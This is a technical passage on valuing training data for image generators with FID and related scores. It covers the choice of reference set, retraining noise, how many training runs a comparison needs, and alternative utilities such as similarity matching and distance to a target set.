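Even with the same training data, the reference set can determine whether better images raise or lower FID. Lee and Pak generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 denoising steps, and compared them with six reference sets. For each set, they used its captions or class names as prompts and generated one image per reference image. More steps generally improved the images according to ImageReward, which predicts human preference.

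The third column of the table gives the typical distance from a reference image to its 80th nearest neighbour in Inception's feature space, so a small number means the reference images are alike. The last two columns show how closely FID followed precision (fidelity) and recall (diversity) as the number of steps changed, where 1 means it followed them perfectly.

| Reference set | FID with more steps | Distance to 80th neighbour | $R^2$ with precision | $R^2$ with recall |
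|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ faces | Improved | 10.6 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| FFHQ faces | Improved | 11.9 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney pictures) | In between | 15.5 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| COCO | Worsened | 14.4 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | Worsened | 14.6 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Flickr30K | Worsened | 16.4 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

Someone choosing between 15 and 50 steps by FID would pick 50 for faces and 15 for COCO. Lee and Pak attribute this to extra steps making the pictures more realistic but less varied. FID mostly followed realism when the reference set was concentrated and variety when it was dispersed.

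To test this, they measured how much FID changed per additional step for each of the six reference sets. The density of the reference set (the average of minus the logarithm of the neighbour distances) explained 70.7% of the variation between sets in this rate of change. With ImageReward in place of the number of steps, density explained 54.8%. The effective rank, which is the number of directions over which the reference features spread, explained 66.1% of the variation in the change per step.

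Density explained more of the variation in slopes for KID (76.3%) and for the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features (82.7%). A buyer who switches to DINOv2 because it agrees better with human judgement still has to choose the reference set carefully.

These percentages overstate the evidence that density is the cause. There are only six reference sets, and the two face sets probably account for much of the result. Among the other four, density doesn't predict the outcome well, since MJHQ-30K is more dispersed than COCO or ImageNet but FID didn't clearly worsen on it. The prompts also changed with the reference set, so the generator drew faces in one test and street scenes in another. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion may suit some of these subjects better than others.

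Their mathematical model explains only part of the pattern. Suppose the reference features vary in $r$ of $D$ directions, with variance 1 in each, and the generator adds random noise of variance $\lambda^2$ in all $D$. For small $\lambda$,

$$\mathrm{FID}=D\lambda^2+2r\left(1-\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}\right)\approx(D-r)\lambda^2$$

Noise counts in full toward FID in directions where the real images don't vary, but adds almost nothing in directions where they already vary a lot. The effective rank is 1,220 for CelebA-HQ and 1,431 for ImageNet. Using these as $r$, with $D=2{,}048$, the same noise would add about a third more to FID on CelebA-HQ than on ImageNet. The model therefore predicts that FID responds less to quality on dispersed sets, but it can't explain why FID got worse on them as quality improved.

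Lee and Pak recommend computing FID against concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, and reporting the density and effective rank alongside the score when the subject matter is broad. The first suggestion helps someone testing a face generator but is of little use to a buyer of street photographs, because FID against a set of portraits would mostly measure how closely the photographs resemble portraits.

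### Averaging over several reference sets

A buyer with several purposes might score each dataset against several reference sets and average the results. Wang, Farnia and colleagues (2023), in *On the Distributed Evaluation of Generative Models*, studied this kind of averaging for networks of phones or hospitals, where each participant can share a score but not its private images. They asked whether the average score ranks generators in the same order as one score against all the images pooled.

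For KID it does. KID is the squared distance between two averages, one for the generated images and one for the real ones, in the space that its kernel defines. Averaging squared distances to several points gives the squared distance to their centre plus a constant. With two points on a line, at 0 and 4, the average for a generator at $g$ is

$$\tfrac12\left[g^2+(g-4)^2\right]=(g-2)^2+4$$

The 4 depends on how far apart the reference sets are and not on the generator, so it can't affect a ranking. The same holds for any number of reference sets, as long as the average weights each one by its share of the pool.

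For FID the order can change, because pooling reference sets with different means adds variance that the averaged score doesn't include. A two-feature example from Wang and colleagues, extended here by one generator, uses two reference sets with means at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Both have variance 1 in each feature and no correlation. The pool has mean $(0,0)$, with variance 2 in the first feature and 1 in the second.

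| Generator | FID against each set | FID against the pool |
|---|---|---|
| A: same mean and variances as the pool | 1.17 | 0 |
| B: mean $(0,0)$, both variances 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| C: mean $(0,0.41)$, both variances 1 | 1.17 | 0.34 |

Averaging the two scores ranks B ahead of A, although A matches the pool's mean and covariance exactly. A and C get the same score against each reference set, so no way of combining those scores can distinguish A from C.

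Wang and colleagues found a similar case with generated faces. They simulated six participants, each with a collection of very similar faces, and compared two settings of StyleGAN2 that differed greatly in variety. The FIDs averaged across participants were almost the same, 195.04 and 195.37, but the FIDs against the pooled faces were 100.49 and 190.93. They chose these participants to make the individual scores agree, so the example shows how large the discrepancy can be but not how often it occurs. In another test, they switched a GAN's training data to a single image partway through training. The averaged FID did not reflect the resulting loss of variety, while the pooled FID and both versions of KID rose sharply.

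A test on CIFAR-10 also shows a limit of KID's consistency. Each of ten participants held the photographs of one class. The two competing image sets were samples from a diffusion model trained on all ten classes and real photographs of airplanes.

| Image set | FID, pooled | FID, averaged | KID, pooled | KID, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 63.99 | 126.05 | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| Real airplanes only | 72.13 | 119.06 | 0.045 | 0.098 |

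Averaging and pooling give different rankings here with FID. With KID they always give the same ranking, but that ranking may not suit the buyer. In this case, KID ranks a set containing only airplanes slightly ahead of the diffusion model's images. This isn't absurd, since the diffusion model was poor, and a different kernel reversed the order by a tiny margin.

With FID, whether to average or pool therefore depends on the goal. Someone who wants one generator that covers both portraits and street scenes should pool the reference images in the proportions they want. Averaging the FIDs computed against each reference set favours a generator whose variety is closer to that of a single set.

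### When a training image counts as harmful

The reference set also determines the value of individual images. Terashita and colleagues judge a GAN's training images by their effect on an evaluation score such as FID rather than on the training loss, because the loss depends heavily on the discriminator's current performance.

Only the judging network sees the training images, so their 2025 method has to trace an indirect effect on the generator. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference that the removal makes to the weights of both networks after $t$ steps of training. Terashita and colleagues approximate how it grows:

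$$\Delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta J_t)\,\Delta_t+r_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $r_t$ is the direct effect of leaving the image out at step $t$, which changes only the judging network. The matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in either network's weights alters the next update to both, so the change in the judging network affects the generator one step later. After the last step $T$, the estimated change in FID is $\nabla\mathrm{FID}\cdot\Delta_T$, where $\nabla\mathrm{FID}$ measures how FID changes with each generator weight.

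The program runs this calculation backwards from $\nabla\mathrm{FID}$ through the saved training steps, which lets it estimate the effect of every training image in one pass. This takes a lot of memory because it needs the weights from every step. A variant that uses only the final weights needs less memory, but it assumes that training has settled into a stable state, which GANs often don't reach.

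Terashita and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining a digit generator, leaving out each of 100 images in turn, and using the Inception Score instead of FID. The full method's ranking agreed with the ranking from retraining significantly better than chance at every training length except the longest, 1,000 steps. They did not run this check on the StyleGAN trained on cats because it would have required too much computation.

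In a simpler experiment, the training data consisted of numbers, 95% from a cluster around 1 and 5% from a cluster around −2, while the validation data came only from the cluster around 1. The method correctly identified the numbers around −2 as harmful, and removing them moved the generator towards the validation data. If 20% of the validation data had come from the cluster around −2, the same training examples would presumably have been helpful and even in short supply.

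The method marked photographs of yellow striped cats as harmful, probably because the generator drew too many such cats. The reference cats were a random part of the same collection, so the label doesn't mean that striped cats were unwanted. Against a reference set of striped cats, the same photographs would probably have had a positive value.

The two variants of the method also led to different results, even though both estimated effects on FID. On the cats, the variant that needs less computation gave a higher density than the full method (0.822 against 0.778) but a lower coverage (0.702 against 0.717). Each was run only once, so these differences may not recur. Terashita and colleagues repeated the digits experiment up to 20 times. Random removal also improved the scores there when they retrained from scratch, and they suspect that it acted like a lower learning rate. Their method still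 did significantly better than random removal.

### A balanced dataset against a skewed reference

Sometimes a buyer wants a dataset to differ from the available real images, for instance because some groups of people are rare in them. In *Data Pruning in Generative Diffusion Models*, Briq, Wang and Kesselheim (2024) tested such a case by sorting the celebrity portraits in CelebA-HQ into 24 clusters using CLIP features. They then made two training sets of equal size. One kept the clusters' original proportions, and the other had equal numbers of portraits from each cluster.

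The generator trained on the balanced set produced a visibly more even mix of faces, but its FID was worse, at 42.63 compared with 34.46 for the generator trained on the original proportions. Briq and colleagues conclude that FID isn't suitable here, because the reference portraits had the same imbalance they were trying to correct. On ImageNet, whose classes are already fairly even in size, the two methods gave FIDs of 12.88 and 12.82.

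The problem comes more from the reference set than from the formula. A buyer who wants an even mix should use an evenly mixed reference, which they can get by giving rare portraits more weight when calculating the reference mean and covariance. Otherwise, a contributor who supplied exactly the missing faces could get a negative value.

### Smaller datasets with better scores

Training length, like the reference set, affects which dataset wins, and it can make a subset look better than the full dataset it came from. In *Pruning then Reweighting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a collection of ten easy ImageNet classes, and on random subsets of it.

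| Share of ImageNette | FID |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20.33 |
| 40% | 21.21 |
| 60% | 23.44 |
| 100% | 25.91 |

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the data is redundant. Redundancy could explain why a fifth of the images is enough, but not why the full set is worse. A random fifth has the same mix of images as the full set, apart from chance differences, so its mix can't be better.

The amount of training is a more likely explanation. All the models trained for 50 epochs, or passes through their data, so training on the 20% subset involved only about a fifth as many weight updates as training on the full dataset. Stable Diffusion could already generate these ten classes, and each further update may have weakened abilities it had learned from a far larger collection. The steady rise from 20% to 100% fits this explanation and makes pure chance less likely. Measuring the FID before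 any fine-tuning and after ten epochs on the full dataset would test it.

Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10, so it had no earlier abilities to lose. More data did help this model. Random subsets of 10%, 20% and 40% gave FIDs of 8.12, 5.64 and 4.45, and the full dataset gave 3.66.

The result of another of their experiments depends on the choice of score. They trained a model called MDT on all of ImageNet and on a selected 20%, giving some classes in the subset more weight.

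| Training data for MDT | FID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 51.18 | 1.45 |
| Selected 20% | 18.49 | 1.02 |
| Selected 20%, classes reweighted | 13.94 | 0.91 |
| All of ImageNet | 17.11 | 0.86 |

The reweighted subset beats the full dataset on FID, but the full dataset still does better on CMMD, which uses CLIP features. The selection rule fits a Gaussian to Inception features and keeps the images most typical under it. FID also compares Gaussians fitted to Inception features, so this overlap may have helped the subset's FID. The overlap can't fully explain the result, because the same rule did much worse than random selection on CIFAR-10.

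Keeping the number of updates the same doesn't make the comparison neutral either. *Geometry-Aware Dataset Condensation for Diffusion Model Training* (Cui, Qin and colleagues, 2026) selects a small subset of ImageNet that resembles the whole. Within each class, the method uses partial optimal transport to match the selected images to the full collection, but can leave up to about 5% of the collection unmatched so that unusual images don't distort the selection. It also matches the mean and variance of the features and gives priority to images that a classifier recognises confidently. It first adds images one at a time, then swaps selected images for better ones.

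The table shows their results for the diffusion model DiT-L/2.

| Selected images | Training updates | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3.43 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 11.01 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 17.09 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 50,000 | 300,000 | 3.34 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

After 100,000 updates, the smallest subset, with 10,000 images, has by far the best FID, but its recall is less than half that of the others. Cui and colleagues explain that the model had seen each of those images 1,280 times, but each image in the 100,000-image subset only 128 times. They fixed the number of updates to compare selection methods at the same subset size, and warn against using the figures to compare sizes. With three times as many updates, the 50,000-image subset has a better FID than the smallest one and still has much higher recall.

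Copying may also have contributed to the low FID of the smallest subset. It contains ten images per class, and a model trained on each one 1,280 times could easily memorise them. When the reference is ImageNet's training set, as is usual, it includes the copied images.

Adding text and visual features to each image during training lowered FID more than the new selection method did. DiT-L/2 had an FID of 35.86 when trained on 10,000 randomly chosen images without these features. With them, random selection gave 4.63, and the new selection method lowered this to 3.43.

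Briq and colleagues also fixed the number of updates, at 120,000, when they removed up to 90% of ImageNet. Nearly every selection method improved FID, and they concluded that much of the data was redundant. But the images in the smaller sets were again repeated more often during training. Their best method kept the most typical images of each cluster. When this method removed more than 75% of the images, a separate measure of diversity fell markedly, while FID worsened much less.

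Training for a fixed number of epochs gives a larger dataset more updates, while training for a fixed number of updates repeats a smaller dataset more often. A buyer could instead train a model on each dataset until its score on a separate validation set stops improving, up to a limit set by the budget. This would compare the datasets nearer their best performance, but it would cost more, and the buyer would have to decide whether a dataset that needs three times as much computation to reach the same score is worth as much.

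## Noise from retraining and how many runs a comparison needs

Training the same model twice on the same images gives two different generators with different FIDs. Training starts from random weights, goes through the images in a random order and, in a diffusion or flow model, mixes fresh random noise into them at every step. Generating the images for scoring also takes random inputs, which adds some further variation. The utility of a dataset is therefore a random quantity. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, suggest defining it as the average score over all the models the training procedure could produce. A buyer can estimate that average from only a few runs, so one dataset may beat another just because its runs were lucky.

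A dataset can change how much results vary between training runs, as well as their average. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. In a small regression example, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the results of separate runs vary much more. A buyer who trains five generators and keeps the best would care about that variation as well as the average.

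### Training one model 25 times

Dufour and colleagues measured this variation for SiT-B/2, a mid-sized flow model that generates 256-pixel ImageNet images. They trained it 25 times for 400,000 steps, changing only the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Each trained model then generated ten sets of 50,000 images, giving 250 FIDs.

The scores ran from 33.59 to 35.69. The ten scores for each generator had a standard deviation of 0.137 on average, while the 25 generators' mean scores had a standard deviation of 0.438, 3.2 times as large. Scoring more images from one generator therefore gives a precise figure for that generator but is little help in predicting the score of another run on the same data.

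To separate the causes, Dufour and colleagues repeated the experiment with some of the seeds fixed.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of FID between runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Initial weights only | 0.294 |
| Order of the images only | 0.221 |
| No seeds | 0.047 |

If the three sources acted independently, they would combine to about 0.50, so their effects overlap somewhat. The last row is a control of 24 runs with identical seeds. These runs can still differ because several GPUs working together can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The final weights typically ended up 5% to 6% apart, but FID hardly changed, so nearly all the variation in the first row comes from the seeds.

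Reusing a good set of initial weights doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Dufour and colleagues combined 10 sets of initial weights with 15 choices of data order and training noise. The set with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 cases, and most sets ranked in the top three in some cases and the bottom three in others.

### Model size, guidance and other scores

Bigger models and longer training don't remove the noise. Dufour and colleagues trained four sizes of SiT for 2 million steps and measured their FID along the way. The standard deviation between runs was always between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.3%. At the end of training, it was 0.74% for the smallest model and 1.42% for the largest. The best run of the largest model reached the worst run's final FID in about half as many steps.

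Tuning the guidance strength reduces the noise. For each pair of training and sampling seeds, Dufour and colleagues searched for the strength with the lowest FID, which took about 14 evaluations per pair. The average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 1.26% of the average to 0.67%. But tuning also changed which runs looked best. The rankings before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.73, and 8 of the 25 runs moved at least five places.

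This improvement was specific to FID. With DINOv2 features, the Fréchet distance varied by 0.86% between runs without guidance and by 0.94% with the tuned guidance. By contrast, recall's standard deviation between samplings was more than three times that between training runs. Recall uses balls around the generated images, which change with every new sample. A buyer who combines several measures may therefore need more training runs for one and more samplings for another.

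Error bars in papers often cover only the variation from sampling. *Learning When to Denoise* (2026) reports an FID of 1.023 ± 0.011 for its own model and 1.056 ± 0.010 for a competitor that trained for four times as many steps. According to the paper, these ranges come from three sampling seeds on one trained copy of each model. If retraining changed the scores by 1.3%, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in ten. With the smaller variation that Dufour and colleagues found under tuned guidance, such a gap would be much rarer.

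Dufour and colleagues recommend adding training runs before adding samplings, and treating any FID gap below about 2% as inconclusive. They advise tuning a model with the same version of FID that will be reported, and choosing the guidance strength by a search like theirs. They also warn against reading much into the best learning rate, because several neighbouring rates give similar results. Their website has a calculator for the 95% margin of error, which is about $0.0254F/\sqrt N$ for an average FID of $F$ over $N$ training runs. At an FID of 15, the margin is 0.38 with one run, and getting it below 0.1 takes 15 runs.

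The 2% rule is too lenient for comparing two single runs. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, so two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 2% about 28% of the time. A threshold of about 3.6% would reduce that to 5%. Dufour and colleagues elsewhere give 3% to 4% as the smallest gain worth reporting from single runs.

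These figures come from one family of models on one dataset, and the experiments took roughly 100,000 GPU-hours. A buyer with a different model or smaller archives would have to measure the noise again.

### Runs needed to compare two datasets

Suppose a buyer trains $n$ generators on each of two datasets, and the FIDs for both have a standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs. The buyer wants a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$. The usual approximation is

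$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The table uses $\sigma=0.438$. Its last column gives the chance that a single run on each dataset would put them in the wrong order.

| True difference in FID | Runs per dataset | Wrong order with one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 76 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 302 | 44% |

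The last column follows from the noise in a single marginal contribution. A contribution is the difference between two runs, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2\times0.438\approx0.62$. A contributor who truly improves FID by 0.5 would appear to make it worse about one time in five.

The estimate of $\sigma$, 0.438, comes from only 25 runs. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.61, so the buyer might need between 8 and 24 runs rather than 13. The estimate also assumes ten samplings per generator. With one sampling it rises to about 0.46, and the buyer needs 14 runs, only one more than before.

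Choosing between two datasets requires less precision than basing a payment on their measured difference in FID. If the true difference is 0.2 points, a buyer with one run per dataset will often choose the worse one, but its true FID is only 0.2 points worse. If a payment depends on the measured difference, it includes the full measurement error, perhaps 0.6 points.

When many datasets are compared, the winner is likely to have had a lucky run. The 25 SiT generators were all trained on the same images, yet the best had a mean FID of 33.75, about one point better than the average of 34.74. If each were thought to come from a different dataset, one dataset would have seemed clearly best. Retraining on the winning dataset with new seeds would give a fairer estimate of its score.

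### Shared seeds

A buyer can use the same seeds for both datasets and compare the runs in pairs. If a seed tends to be lucky or unlucky for both, part of its effect cancels in the difference. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula for this saving. When both datasets have the same standard deviation, the variance of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

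$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores that share a seed. With a correlation of 0.9, the 76 runs needed to detect a difference of 0.2 would fall to about 8. With no correlation, pairing doesn't help, and with a negative correlation it makes the comparison noisier.

Sharma tested pairing in an economic simulation, comparing learned tax policies with and without a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. A buyer can't infer from those results how large the correlation would be for generators trained on different photographs. A shared seed gives both generators the same initial weights, but their batches contain different images. When Dufour and colleagues kept the initial weights and changed the data order and training noise, the rankings of the weights had an average correlation of only 0.36. At that correlation,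 sharing just the initial weights would save about a third of the runs at most.

Pairing should work better when the datasets are almost identical. *LoRIF* (2026) measures the effect of removing single examples from a language model's training data by deleting each example from its batch and leaving every later batch unchanged. The test still used 50 paired seeds for each of 50 examples, a total of 2,550 training runs including those on the full data.

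Sharing sampling seeds takes less compute but reduces only the sampling noise. *Shiva-DiT* (2026) compares two generators using the same prompts and five shared sampling seeds, and one has the lower FID with every seed, by 0.74 to 1.36. That is good evidence about these two trained generators, but retraining them could change the gap.

Before running the full comparison, a buyer can measure how much pairing helps. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot with about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences, then calculating how many more seeds the comparison needs. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate, so the number of runs actually needed could be half or three times the calculated number.

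### Averaging over many subsets

Shapley and Banzhaf values average many marginal contributions, which should average out some of the noise. Wang and Jia tested this on 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabeled. They used classifier accuracy as the utility and calculated the images' values five times with different training seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

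Leave-one-out does badly because each value depends on just two scores. The Banzhaf value gives all groups equal weight, so a single unlucky run has less influence on it than on the Shapley value. Wang and Jia prove that, of a broad class of valuation rules that includes all three, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in the scores before any clearly distinguishable pair of contributors swaps ranks.

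A ranking can be stable and still be poor at finding mislabeled images. In a larger test on CIFAR-10, Wang and Jia gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and marked the 10% with the lowest values as suspicious. Banzhaf values had an F1 score of 0.22, against 0.15 for Shapley values and 0.09 for leave-one-out. Marking images at random would score about 0.10.

The Banzhaf value also uses every run to estimate every contributor's value. Suppose the buyer trains one generator on each of 100 random groups of contributors. Each contributor's value is the average utility of the roughly 50 groups that include them minus that of the roughly 50 that don't. Retraining noise of 0.438 per run adds an error of about $0.438\times2/\sqrt{100}\approx0.09$ to each value. With 20 contributors, leave-one-out would need 1,050 runs to get the retraining noise this low, 50 on the full dataset and 50 without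 each contributor.

Differences between the random groups still cause error. The groups that include a given archive may happen to include more of the other good archives. If the FIDs of the groups vary with a standard deviation of 5, this adds an error of about 1.0 to each value, far more than the retraining noise does. Estimating all the contributors' values together, as Lin and colleagues do for Shapley values, can remove part of this error. With a fixed number of runs, training once on each of many groups is also better than training several times on each of a few, because every new group reduces both errors.

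Retraining noise can also make a valuation method look worse than it is. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) studied the usual check, which compares a method's predictions with the results of models retrained on random subsets. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the variance from retraining noise was typically 3.43 times the variance from the choice of subset. At that ratio, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the results of single runs. The ratios for two language tasks were lower, at 0.19 and 0.39.

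Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least twice on each subset. They use the disagreement between runs on the same subset to measure how much of the variation is noise, and subtract that part before calculating the correlation. With two runs per subset, they could predict the result that the usual check gives with five, and they matched the usual check's accuracy with two to five times fewer runs in total.

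This kind of noise may partly explain why the estimated values for celebrity portraits did poorly in the test by Lin and colleagues, if they trained only one model per group. The correction gives a fairer measure of how accurate the values are overall, but it doesn't make any celebrity's estimated value more accurate.

### Large contributors instead of single images

Removing more data usually has a larger effect on FID, while the retraining noise stays about the same. Suppose that removing an archive of 10,000 photographs worsens FID by 0.5, that every photograph contributes equally, and that detecting the archive's effect takes 13 runs with the archive and 13 without it. Removing a single photograph would worsen FID by only 0.00005. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting this change would take over a billion runs with the photograph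 and as many without it.

Experience with other models supports this. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that retraining noise often hides the effect of removing one data point, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the effects of removing groups of points as more stable. Noise may also explain why leave-one-out did so poorly on the paintings that Lin and colleagues used, since each artist supplied only about 19 of the 5,000 paintings.

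The three archives in the earlier example are large enough that noise matters little. Removing archive B raises FID from 8 to 10, and if each score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference has a standard deviation of only about 0.17. But removing an archive that mostly duplicates the others could change FID too little to distinguish from noise, even if the archive is large.

### Cheaper retraining

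When each training run takes less compute, the same budget allows more runs. Lin and colleagues compared full retraining, fine-tuning and fine-tuning of a pruned model under the same computing budget. Fine-tuning the pruned model gave the best predictions because it covered the most groups of contributors.

Starting every run from the same trained model may also reduce the noise. *NoiseRater* (2026) continues training one ImageNet diffusion model from a shared checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights) for 80,000 steps with different seeds. The standard deviation between runs was 0.02 to 0.13 at FIDs of about 56 to 62, or at most about 0.2% of the score. Each estimate comes from only two or three runs, so the exact values are uncertain. If the standard deviation were 0.1, detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 4 runs per dataset by the formula, instead of 76.

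Part of this gain comes from leaving out the variation between checkpoints. All the runs start from the same checkpoint, and the datasets might rank differently if the runs started from another. If the checkpoint was already trained on every contributor's images, a short period of fine-tuning may also not remove their influence. More runs from the same checkpoint would reduce the remaining noise but would not correct these errors.

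A buyer who wants to improve a particular existing model doesn't have these problems if the model was never trained on the archives. Fine-tuning that model is the actual task rather than an approximation of it, so a few runs per archive may be enough.

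## Other utility functions for generative training data

Using FID as a utility function requires training a new generator for every group of contributors, and a given difference between scores isn't always worth the same amount. Researchers have proposed several other ways to value training data. The same four requirements apply to each: the number should reflect the buyer's purpose, treat all datasets alike, exceed its measurement error and, for payments, have a meaningful scale.

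| Utility function | What the buyer trains | What one unit means |
|---|---|---|
| FID of a trained generator | A generator for each group of contributors | A squared distance in Inception's feature space |
| Similarity matching | One generator on all the data | The credit for one perfect generated image |
| Distance to a target set | Nothing | A distance that depends on the chosen kernel |
| Accuracy at a task | A generator and a classifier for each group | One more percentage point of real images classified correctly |
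| Average preference score | A generator for each group | A change in how much people are predicted to like the images |

### Matching generated images with training images

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *GMValuator*, value training images by how closely generated images resemble them. The buyer trains one generator on everyone's data, and the method then divides the credit for each generated image:

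1. CLIP computes features for all the training and generated images. A compressed version of these features allows a quick search for the training images that resemble a given generated image.
2. A slower and more accurate measure, such as LPIPS or the newer DreamSim, calculates the distance $d_{ij}$ between each of these candidates $i$ and the generated image $j$. The $k$ closest candidates share the credit.
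3. A network called MANIQA gives the generated image a quality score $q_j$ between 0 and 1, so that training images earn less for resembling a bad picture.
4. Each of the $k$ candidates gets a share that falls with its distance, and a training image's value is the sum of its shares over all generated images:

$$\phi_i=\sum_j q_j\,\frac{e^{-d_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}e^{-d_{lj}}}$$

The inner sum covers the $k$ candidates for image $j$, and a training image outside that group gets nothing for it.

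Suppose a generated image has a quality of 0.8 and its three closest training images are at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Those training images receive shares of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22. If the distances were measured in units a tenth as large, they would be 2, 3 and 5, and the shares would be 0.56, 0.21 and 0.03. The problem of scale therefore remains, because the choice of unit determines how much more the closest image receives than the others.

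Yang and colleagues argue that FID and similar scores are unsuitable for valuing data because generators have no performance measure as robust as a classifier's accuracy, so values can change with the choice of score. They also object that retraining takes a lot of compute. Their own method's results likewise depend on the choice of distance measure. On ImageNet, they checked how many of the 30 training images closest to a generated image belonged to the same class, and the share was 77% with DreamSim, 50% with LPIPS and 42% with plain pixel distance.

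This class check was one of four tests. On CIFAR-10 the share was 78%, compared with 6% for an earlier method that traces influence through training, although the generator in that comparison was poor. On celebrity portraits, 99% of the five closest matches had the same gender label as the generated face. When Yang and colleagues added 100 noisy images to a set of handwritten digits, their method ranked the noisy images lower than the 2021 influence method of Terashita and colleagues did. Valuing the digits took about 1.3 hours with LPIPS and 4.7 hours with DreamSim, the most accurate version, compared with 4.0 hours for the influence method. Yang and colleagues' method works with any kind of generator.

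### Whether resemblance shows contribution

The class and attribute tests show that the method finds similar images, as intended, but not that the generator learned from those images. A test with airplane photographs comes closer to showing this. Yang and colleagues trained a GAN on one group of photographs and left out another. The training photographs had an average value of 1.63 and the unused ones 0.32. If the groups were equally large, the unused photographs received about 16% of the total value. The test was also easier than one with a random split, because the researchers chose groups that occupied separate regions on a map of image similarity.

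Retraining measures a training image's influence more directly. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, trained a diffusion model on 384 small greyscale images, then trained 384 more models, each with a different image blacked out. They kept the initial weights and the order of the images the same. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image in 283 cases, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Resemblance is therefore somewhat informative about influence, but in 72% of cases the lists had no images in common. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since small changes in training can alter a generated picture in arbitrary ways.

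Dai and Gifford also found that individual sources have less influence as training sets grow, until some generated images don't depend noticeably on any single source. GMValuator would still divide the full credit for such an image among its $k$ closest matches.

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) says that visual similarity is not always reliable, and that choosing training data requires values that predict the effect of removing it. *GUDA* (2026) reports that CLIP similarity can compete with other methods at ranking groups of training images but is typically worse at identifying the most important group. In one example from *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers removed the training images that CLIP had matched with a car the model had drawn. They then retrained the model with the same seed, and it still drew a car.

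Similarity matching suits a buyer who wants to know whose work the output looks like, perhaps for licensing. It is much weaker evidence of what the generator would lose without an archive. It also gives archives a new way to manipulate payments, because uploading ten slight variations of a photograph can take ten of the $k$ places. Removing only exact duplicates doesn't prevent this.

### Distance from a dataset to a target

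A buyer can avoid generators altogether by measuring how far a dataset lies from a target set. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, consider a buyer who sees a small preview from each vendor and wants to know which vendor's full data would be closest to the target. They define the value of a vendor's distribution $P$ as

$$\Upsilon(P)=-\mathrm{MMD}(P,P^*)$$

where $P^*$ is the target distribution. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the kernel-based distance between two averages that KID estimates in squared form.

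The absence of a square gives the number a clearer scale. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a vendor's images comes from an unwanted source $Q$ and the rest from the target. The average of the mixture then lies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from the target's average to that of $Q$, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,P^*)=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{MMD}(Q,P^*)$$

A vendor with 20% unwanted images loses twice as much value as one with 10%. With a squared distance such as KID, it would lose four times as much. These ratios hold only if all vendors have the same kind of unwanted images. Even then, the buyer has to decide what a 10% reduction in unwanted images is worth.

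Xu and colleagues also prove how large a difference between previews must be before a buyer can trust it. If the kernel never exceeds 1 and the two previews and the target set each contain $m$ images, the measured values must differ by more than

$$2\left(b+\frac{4}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

where a larger $b$ gives more confidence. For 95% confidence, the required difference is about 0.16 with 10,000 images and 0.52 with 1,000. If the unwanted images lie at a distance of 0.5 from the target, 0.16 corresponds to a difference of about 33 percentage points in their share. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors should be much smaller.

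Xu and colleagues compared the values with the performance of models trained on each vendor's data. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with unwanted ones, the correlation was 0.76, but it fell to 0.56 when the vendors' pooled data replaced the target. For house prices, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.77. A version of the method that also used the labels reached 0.99 on the photographs. These results support using a proper target set, but they come from classifiers and regression models, not image generators.

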